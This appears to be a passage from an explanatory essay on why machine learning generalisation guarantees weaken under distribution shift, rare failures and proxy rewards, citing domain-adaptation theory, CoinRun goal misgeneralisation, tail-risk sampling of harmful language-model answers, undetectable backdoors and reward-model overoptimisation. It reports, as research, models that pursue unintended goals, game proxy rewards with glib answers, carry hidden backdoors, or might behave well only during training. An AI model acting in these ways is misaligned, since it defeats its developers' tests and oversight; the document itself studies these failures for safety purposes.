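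Researchers call this shortcut learning, because the network picks up a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what people meant by the task. The free-energy formula suggests when more data will fix it. Suppose a network is trained to recognise cows, and a few of the cows in the training photographs stand on beaches. A rule based on grass then has a higher loss than a rule based on the animal, so with enough photographs the odds favour the animal rule. But if every cow stands on grass and nothing else does, the two rules have the same loss. If the λ of the grass rule is lower by 2, the odds in its favour after n photographs are n² to one, or 100 million to one after 10,000, and more photographs from the same source only increase them.

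The claim that neural networks favour simple rules risks being circular. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on whether training tends to produce AI systems with hidden aims, objects that "simple" is ambiguous and can become another word for "likely". The objection is fair when someone calls a rule simple only because a network learned it. It is weaker against the experiments with seven inputs, because the complexity score there doesn't depend on the network.

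### Predicting a large language model

Current theory predicts very little about which of two behaviours a large language model will learn when both fit its training data. The work on random weights describes a network before training. In the GPT-2 models that Goldblum and colleagues tested, most of the preference for simple sequences came from the training text. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of those biases, found that theoretical understanding of generalisation in deep learning was still limited.

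The theory better explains the order in which small models learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small language models first learned which word tends to follow another, then longer word sequences, and only later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. This fits the idea that simpler solutions come first. But researchers can estimate λ for a solution only from a network that has already learned it. To compare an intended rule with a shortcut, they first need a model that has learned each one, so λ can help explain a result but is much less useful for predicting one.

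Fine-tuning makes forecasting harder because the bias then depends on everything the model learned earlier. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that researchers know little about how fine-tuning changes a model's internal workings, and that further training can easily undo the safety behaviour that fine-tuning adds.

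## What remains of the guarantee when deployment differs from training?

A company can measure how well a network works on a fresh test set, even without a theory of what the network will learn. But the resulting guarantee covers only the distribution the test requests came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. The chatbot company would face this if it trained its filter on requests from office workers and then opened the chatbot to schools.

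The proofs use the i.i.d. assumption in two ways. Independence keeps the average loss on many examples close to its mean, and the shared distribution makes that mean equal to the risk on new requests. In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, each Zᵢ has mean R(f) only because the test requests come from the same stream as the next request. The VC proof swaps examples between two samples, which leaves all probabilities unchanged only if both samples come from the same distribution. Let S be the training distribution and T the deployment distribution. If T differs from S, a test on 10,000 requests from S still estimates R_S(f) to within 1.4 points, but it does not bound R_T(f).

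More data from S helps with requests that are rare in S, but not with requests that never occur in it. If one request in 10,000 is in Finnish, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 contains no Finnish, and a 0.005% chance that a sample of 100,000 contains none. If S contains no Finnish, no sample from it does either. If S contains no Finnish but 30% of the requests in use are in Finnish, the filter could be right on every request from S and wrong on 30% of those in use, whether the company trained it on ten thousand examples or ten billion.

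Zhu and colleagues extend their bounds to models that act over several steps, but exclude environments that change between training and deployment, such as live online tools.

### A bound that allows for a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting will work in another. They assumed plenty of labelled examples from the old setting but few or none from the new one, as when a spam filter trained on many people's e-mail goes to a new user. Their bound holds for every function f in a hypothesis class:

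R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ div(S, T) + λ.

- R_S(f) is the true risk on the training distribution, which the earlier bounds limit.
- ½ div(S, T) measures how different the inputs look to this class. For any two functions in the class, compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in use. Half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair.
- λ is the best joint error, the lowest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) for any single function h in the class.

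The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the function with the best joint error.

1. If f mislabels a request, then either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree. So R_T(f) is at most R_T(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree in use.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in training plus ½ div(S, T).
3. In training, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_S(f) + R_S(h*).

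For a small example, take the filter that blocks every request above a threshold on its harm score, and let the score have only three values:

| Harm score | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 10% | 40% |
| High | 40% | 30% |

Suppose all middle and high requests in training are harmful and all low ones are harmless. The trained filter blocks middle and high requests and makes no errors. Two thresholds disagree on one score or on several neighbouring scores, and the largest change in share is the 30 points for middle requests. Half the divergence is therefore 30 points. The other two quantities depend on the correct labels in use:

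- If middle requests are still harmful, the filter makes no errors in use. The best joint error is zero and the bound is 30%.
- If middle requests are now harmless, perhaps because they come from pupils with chemistry homework, the filter is wrong on 40% of requests. The best joint function blocks only high requests. It is wrong on 10% of requests in training and none in use, so λ is 10%. The bound is 0 + 30% + 10% = 40%, which is exactly the filter's true risk.

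The company's labelled training requests and unlabelled new requests look the same in both cases, so it cannot determine from those data whether λ is 0 or 10%. It has to label some new requests to find out, and it could then use them to directly measure the filter's error on new requests.

Developers without such labels have to assume that λ is small. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if one labelling rule is correct in both settings and the class contains that rule. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls a term in another bound of this type "non-estimable" too.

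The divergence, by contrast, requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. In the example, the best such classifier guesses that middle requests are new. It is wrong on 10% of the old requests and 60% of the new ones, and subtracting the sum of these rates from 1 gives the same 30 points. With m′ unlabelled requests from each setting and a class of VC dimension d, sampling error adds

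4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ).

For the nine-number filter with δ = 0.05, this is 57 points with 10,000 requests from each setting and 7 points with a million.

One popular approach is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution in training and deployment, which makes the divergence small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error of such methods. For example, suppose 10% of training requests and 40% of deployment requests are harmful. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, any filter that uses only those features blocks the same share p of requests in each. Its error is at least the gap between p and 10% in training, and at least the gap between p and 40% in deployment. The two errors therefore add up to at least 30%, so matching the features makes the divergence small but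 forces λ to be at least 30%.

### What no method can do without new labels

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studied learners with labelled examples from the old setting and only unlabelled ones from the new. It considered three assumptions: the inputs are similar in both settings, some function in the class does well in both, and each input has the same distribution of labels in both (covariate shift). It proved that if either of the first two is dropped, no such learner can be sure of success, even when the other two assumptions hold.

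Two variations on the threshold filter show why:

- *The inputs differ.* Suppose no training request has a middle score, but 40% of new ones do. One threshold is right about every request in both settings, and no request changes its label. But the training data do not show whether that threshold lies above or below the middle score. Whichever the company chooses, it will be wrong on 40% of new requests in one of the two cases.
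- *No function does well in both settings.* Suppose the company moves from English to Finnish, and harm scores have the same distribution in both languages. In English they identify harmful requests perfectly, but in Finnish they are unrelated to harm and half the requests are harmful. Each text still has a fixed label and the divergence is zero, but the filter's error rises from 0 to 50%. The unlabelled Finnish scores would look the same if the filter worked perfectly.

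Stronger assumptions give only limited help. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even when a small class contains a perfect function for the new setting, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some cases, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

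### When reweighting works

There is one case in which unlabelled data from the new setting are enough. It requires covariate shift, and every kind of new request must also occur in training. The company gives each training example x the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), which says how much more common that request is in use than in training. The average weighted loss on the training distribution is then

Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p_T(x) · loss(x),

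and the right-hand side is the true risk in use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this method, importance weighting, to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000.

With the shares from the earlier table, suppose a filter has the following error rates, which are the same in both settings:

| Harm score | Error rate | Contribution to risk in training | Weight | Contribution to risk in use |
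|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1.0 points | 0.6 | 0.6 points |
| Middle | 20% | 2.0 points | 4 | 8.0 points |
| High | 5% | 2.0 points | 0.75 | 1.5 points |
| Total | | 5.0% | | 10.1% |

Without labelling any new requests, the company can therefore learn that the filter's risk will double. Even without calculating the weights, it would know that the risk in use is at most the largest weight times the risk in training, which here is 4 × 5% = 20%.

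Large weights make the estimate less certain. A weighted loss can now be as high as 4 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 examples grows from 1.4 to 5.4 points. Getting back to 1.4 points takes sixteen times as many examples. If some kind of request is a thousand times as common in use as in training, the margin is far above 100%. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) cites guarantees whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the weights have an upper limit and n^(−3/8) when they do not. Without the limit, halving the error takes about six times as many examples instead of four. If a kind of request never occurs in training, its weight would be infinite and there is no example to apply it to.

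The company also has to know the weights. Much of the theory assumes that they are bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. For free text, the company would have to estimate them from coarse features such as the harm score. Reweighting by this score works only if the share of harmful requests at each score stays the same. If requests with middling scores have become harmless, the weights give four times as much influence to examples whose labels no longer apply. The impossibility theorems of Ben David and colleagues include pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

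### Equal scores, different models

A shift can also expose differences between models that seemed interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Underspecification differs from the case in which a shortcut improves the training score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that fits such data well will tend to use the ink. When a problem is underspecified, the shortcut gives no advantage on the training data, so whether a model uses it depends on accidents of training.

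One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so we can estimate only that difference from early data. β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 10% a day, but about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

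For a test on real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single starting point that had already learned from about 300 million other images. They then tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

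| Model | Ordinary test images | Pixelated | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies on pixelated images were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would differ by about ten points. A copy's ordinary test score did little to predict its accuracy on distorted images. But pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, so most of the loss was common to all the copies, and underspecification explains only the variation around the average.

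D'Amour and colleagues found more variation in behaviour in their language experiment. They trained the language model BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had nearly equal test scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Depending on the model, the correlation across professions between these ratings and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, and the ordinary test scores did not show which.

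### The coin at the end of the level

A model that fails under a shift may become incompetent. In goal misgeneralisation, however, the system keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its trainers intended. The best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end.

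When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the two goals could not be told apart from the training data. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that an agent trained this way beat a baseline by only 3.63%, a margin that could be due to its skill at avoiding hazards.

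Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to seek the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different goals, both of them wrong.

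The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level also went for coins anywhere, including places where they had never seen one.

People draw opposite lessons from this. Optimists point out that countless strategies other than seeking the coin would also fit the altered levels, such as memorising where the coin was in each one. A learner that picked at random among all the strategies that fit would almost never find the intended one, but training did find it. Optimists conclude that the number of bad alternatives is a poor guide to what training produces.

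Pessimists answer that the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew what it was. The original agent was trained with a correct reward on 100,000 varied levels, and its training scores did not reveal that it was ignoring the coin. Developers who have not thought of a possible confusion will not know to add examples that resolve it.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. As with the photographs of cows on grass, more training levels help only if some of them distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that networks can learn an intended goal from few distinguishing examples, but it does not show that ordinary training data will contain them.

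The share of training levels that must separate the intended goal from a proxy also varies. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar game in which ordinary training still failed when 1% of levels separated the goals. At that share, a method that prioritises levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score succeeded, because it showed the agent the separating levels more often. This method works only if the level generator sometimes produces such levels.

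In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) explain why this failure needs a different remedy from incompetence. Suppose an agent plans using learned models of the world and of reward. Improving its model of the world usually makes it more competent in new settings, but if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong goal.

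### Language models in new environments

Large language models have seen far more varied data than a game-playing agent, so fewer situations are new to them. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how well further training carries over from one environment to another. They took two versions of Qwen2.5, with three and seven billion parameters, trained each by reinforcement learning in one of five text-based environments, and tested it in all five. These are the changes in score for the larger version:

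| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 points | +4.8 points |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Some scores changed much more than the averages suggest. Training on BabyAI cut the score on WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3, while training on SearchQA raised it to 47.1. Skills carried over much better within one environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on several environments, mixed or one after another, gave better results overall. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the gaps may be smaller in deployed systems.

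New kinds of tasks in a familiar environment seem to fall in between. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained an agent on four types of AlfWorld task and tested it on two others. The agent succeeded on 58.1% and 36.0% of these, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for prompting without training. A training method designed to encourage exploration added a further 23 and 14 percentage points.

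Training directly in an unfamiliar environment doesn't always solve the problem. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) examined puzzles such as Sokoban and Sudoku, in formats unlike the models' earlier training data. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the success rate of a model's most likely attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. This suggests that the models were settling on a few strategies instead of discovering new ones.

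Broad pretraining therefore reduces the number of unfamiliar situations but does not eliminate them. The image classifier results are consistent with this. BiT, a larger model than ResNet-50 trained on far more images, was nearly three times as accurate on pixelated images, but its copies still varied far more on distorted images than on ordinary ones. It is also hard to tell from appearances which situations are unfamiliar. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that neither realism nor similarity of wording was the main factor in how well an agent's training carried over. Training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents better for a simulated science laboratory than training on realistic household tasks did.

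## Can a model with a low average error still fail dangerously?

If new requests after deployment are still independent draws from the training distribution, the bounds hold, but they only limit the average error. Suppose two chatbot filters each mislabel one request in 10,000, so they have the same true risk under the 0–1 loss. The first wrongly blocks a few harmless questions about cooking. The second gets those right but lets through all requests for help with building a weapon, which make up one in 10,000 of the total.

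The company could replace the 0–1 loss with an estimate of harm, say 1 for a wrongly blocked question and 1,000,000 for a weapon request that gets through. The average loss per request is then 0.0001 for the first filter and 100 for the second. But the largest possible loss is now a million times higher, and so is Hoeffding's margin. With 10,000 test requests, the margin is about 13,600, far too wide to tell the filters apart. As with the rare Finnish requests, there is also a 37% chance that the test set contains no weapon requests, in which case the dangerous filter gets a perfect score.

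### Safety as more than a low average

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, compared this way of training models with what engineers mean by safety. He took his definition from earlier work by Möller and Hansson on safety across many kinds of engineering. It uses three terms:

- A *harm* is an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds some threshold. A blurry video is unwanted but not a harm.
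- *Risk* is the expected cost of harm when we know how likely each outcome is.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of those probabilities, which more knowledge could remove in principle but perhaps not in practice.

Safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. Varshney argues that minimising average loss addresses only risk, and does so imperfectly because the usual loss functions measure how far a prediction is from the correct answer rather than the harm a mistake causes.

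Distribution shift causes some of the uncertainty, but some remains without it, because a sample from the right distribution has almost no examples in its rare regions. The model's answers there depend entirely on its inductive bias. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. If the data contain only one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, there is very little evidence about whether such a person will resign. When a model is used only a few times, its observed error rate can also be well above its true risk. If a clinic uses a diagnostic model with a true risk of 1% on 20 patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake, and a single mistake makes the error rate 5%.

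Varshney mentions that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probabilities. If we had the right costs and probabilities, minimising the expected cost would cover everything in his definition. So his criticism applies to average prediction error as developers normally calculate it, not to averages in general. But a training sample doesn't supply the probabilities of events too rare to appear in it.

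Varshney divides applications into two types. In Type A, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, mistakes can ruin lives, and developers often have few cases and are unsure whether their data are representative. In Type B, such as choosing news stories for a web page or the compression level of a video stream, mistakes do little harm and developers can test on millions or billions of clicks. He thinks minimising average loss is enough for Type B but not for Type A. Varshney and Alemzadeh later put surgical robots and self-driving cars in the dangerous group, and advertising, recommendations and spam filters in the other.

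A public chatbot doesn't fit this division well. It has the scale of a news page, but a few of its answers could do as much damage as a bad medical decision. The division works because harmful mistakes and scarce data tend to occur together. A chatbot's developer has plenty of data, but the chatbot's scale also gives rare failures many more chances to happen.

### How many clean tests are enough?

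If a system fails on a fraction p of uses, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record therefore satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Specialists in drug safety call this the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one patient in 500.

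| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors, would require about 1.5 trillion failure-free tests for the middle row. One failure during testing raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

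Varshney and Alemzadeh mention a self-driving car that failed to brake for a tall white truck against a bright sky, the first known fatality in over 130 million miles of automated driving. By the rule of three, 130 million miles without a death are compatible with a rate as high as one death every 43 million miles.

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and a system with no recorded failures may never fail. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can overstate how often some side effects occur. The limit can also be too low if unnoticed failures are counted as successes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. For example, if the company's reviewers catch only half of the bad answers, the limit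 doubles to 6/n.

### Failures that appear once in thousands of answers

Language models draw their answers at random, so even a single request has a range of possible outcomes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. They used no tricks to get around the refusals. They first took each model's single most predictable answer, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request:

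| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, about 9.5% of requests would have at least one harmless answer counted as harmful. That could explain much of the figure for Olmo, but not the figures for the Llama models or Qwen.

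Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the same reweighting that corrects for covariate shift. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, drew answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000. Out of 500 draws, about 50 are harmful, each has a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing repeatedly from the original model, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

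Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A developer who tested only the original wording, even ten thousand times, would probably have missed the problem.

### Forecasting beyond the test set

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in testing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries that never produce the behaviour in a test can still have small but different elicitation probabilities, and those with the highest probabilities matter most.

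Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. For a large class of distributions, the theory of extreme values predicts that

−ln Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k)

for large n, where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the two constants to the ten most dangerous queries in a test set and extend the curve. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

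They tested this on simulated attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer, because that takes much less computation.

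A developer's conclusions depend on two assumptions. The first is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers adapt to the model. The second is that the curve keeps its shape beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six orders, which they think is possible but could not test.

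Better measurements of elicitation probabilities would improve the inputs to such forecasts. Angell and colleagues' method provides such measurements, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another that does. Even with these methods, the curve can give a warning only if some test queries come at least slightly close to producing the behaviour.

### A failure without near misses

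Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can build in a failure that produces no near misses. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, then checks its accuracy on held-out applications. A dishonest firm could return a classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last digits of the amount.

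The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from one without the backdoor. The two classifiers therefore have practically the same accuracy on the bank's held-out applications. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor. They left open whether this extends to other popular training methods.

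The bank's test correctly shows that the classifier's true risk is low, because the inputs that open the backdoor have almost no probability under D, the distribution of ordinary applications. If an input had to match 128 secret bits, a random one would do so with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At a billion uses a day, the first accidental match would take more than 10²⁹ days on average. The danger comes from people who deliberately choose inputs that open the backdoor. High test accuracy is good evidence that ordinary users will rarely meet an error, but it is no evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

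The theorem assumes a malicious trainer. It doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a mechanism. Whether a model could learn on its own to behave well only during training (scheming) is a separate question.

### Optimising a score that is nearly right

A low average error can also mislead when developers train a model on a proxy reward, as they often do. A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for what they want. To train a chatbot, for example, developers may ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, and then train the chatbot to score highly. The reward model can have a very low average error on a held-out test of answers collected before this last step, but a higher error on the trained chatbot's answers, because the training favours answers that the reward model overrates.

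Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong only about the rarest:

| Answer | Share | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Glib nonsense | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error is only 0.001, and it correctly ranks about 99% of the pairs of answers that differ in quality. The company now uses best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score:

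| N | Average score | Average true quality | Share of glib answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | almost 100% |

The regret of a policy (a rule for choosing answers) is how far its true reward falls short of the best available. Always giving a good answer would earn 0.9, so the regret with N = 10,000 is 0.9. The reward model is unchanged, and its average error on the original answers is still 0.001.

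Real systems show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured the true reward as training moved a language model away from its starting point. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises the usual pattern, in which the true reward improves for a while, then often starts to fall, though larger reward models and more training data reduce the effect.

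*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training. After training, the model got 141 of 320 held-out questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the general mathematics. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original policy π₀. For a new policy π, let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π gives, which measures how far it concentrates on answers that used to be rare. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

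average error on π's answers ≤ √( C(π) · ε² ).

In the example, ε² is 0.001. With N = 10,000, almost all of the policy's answers are glib, compared with one in 1,000 before, so C is about 1,000. The limit is therefore √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which equals the reward model's actual error on these answers.

A better method of choosing answers cannot fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any method. For any C* from 16 up to the largest possible value, some true reward and some reward model with mean squared error ε² give the method a regret of at least ¼√(C*·ε²), compared with some policy whose C is at most C*. If one in 1,000 answers is among the best and ε² is 0.001, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.25. Several conditions make the outcome better than this worst case.

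One is a limit on how strongly the policy can favour rare answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses a policy that picks at random from the top 1/M of the original answers, as ranked by the reward model. With M = 10, the top tenth in the example consists of the good answers and the glib ones, and only 1% of the policy's picks are glib. The average quality is 0.891, higher than best-of-N achieves for any N. This works because good answers were fairly common among the original answers. If they had been rarer than the glib ones, the chatbot could not have concentrated on them without risking the same failure.

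A reward model that is accurate everywhere, not just on average, would also be enough. If its error is at most ε on every answer, the policy that scores highest has a regret of at most 2ε, by the same uniform convergence argument used for empirical risk minimisation. Developers can get closer to this by collecting new human judgements on the kinds of answers that optimisation leads to. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret using the error that remains after such corrections and a measure of how well the labelled answers cover the ones that matter. The error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large, so it matters a great deal which answers developers label.

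Some errors are harmless. If the reward model gave glib answers 0.8 instead of 1, its average error would be 0.0008, nearly the same as before. But good answers would always score higher than glib ones, and best-of-N would keep improving towards 0.9. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors can help training, while a reward that ranks policies correctly can slow it down.

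The size of the average error is therefore a rough guide at best. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of wrong labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the others. A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the performance of the resulting policy under best-of-N sampling, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

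Developers can catch a collapse like the one at N = 10,000 by asking people to rate a few dozen answers from the finished chatbot. Milder optimisation is harder to judge. Going from one draw to ten raises average quality from 0.54 to 0.75, a clear improvement by any ordinary test, but it also makes glib answers ten times as common. At a billion answers a day, the number of glib answers rises from one million to about ten million.

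## Does a bias that favours generalisation also favour the intended goals?

A chatbot trained with a flawless reward model could still learn a goal its developers did not intend, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Networks generalise because training favours some functions over the many others that fit the data. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this bias also favours the intended goals.

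### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the built-in values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, objected that the examples would not determine what such a machine counts as happiness. A 256 by 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A vast number of these sortings would fit any realistic set of labelled photographs.

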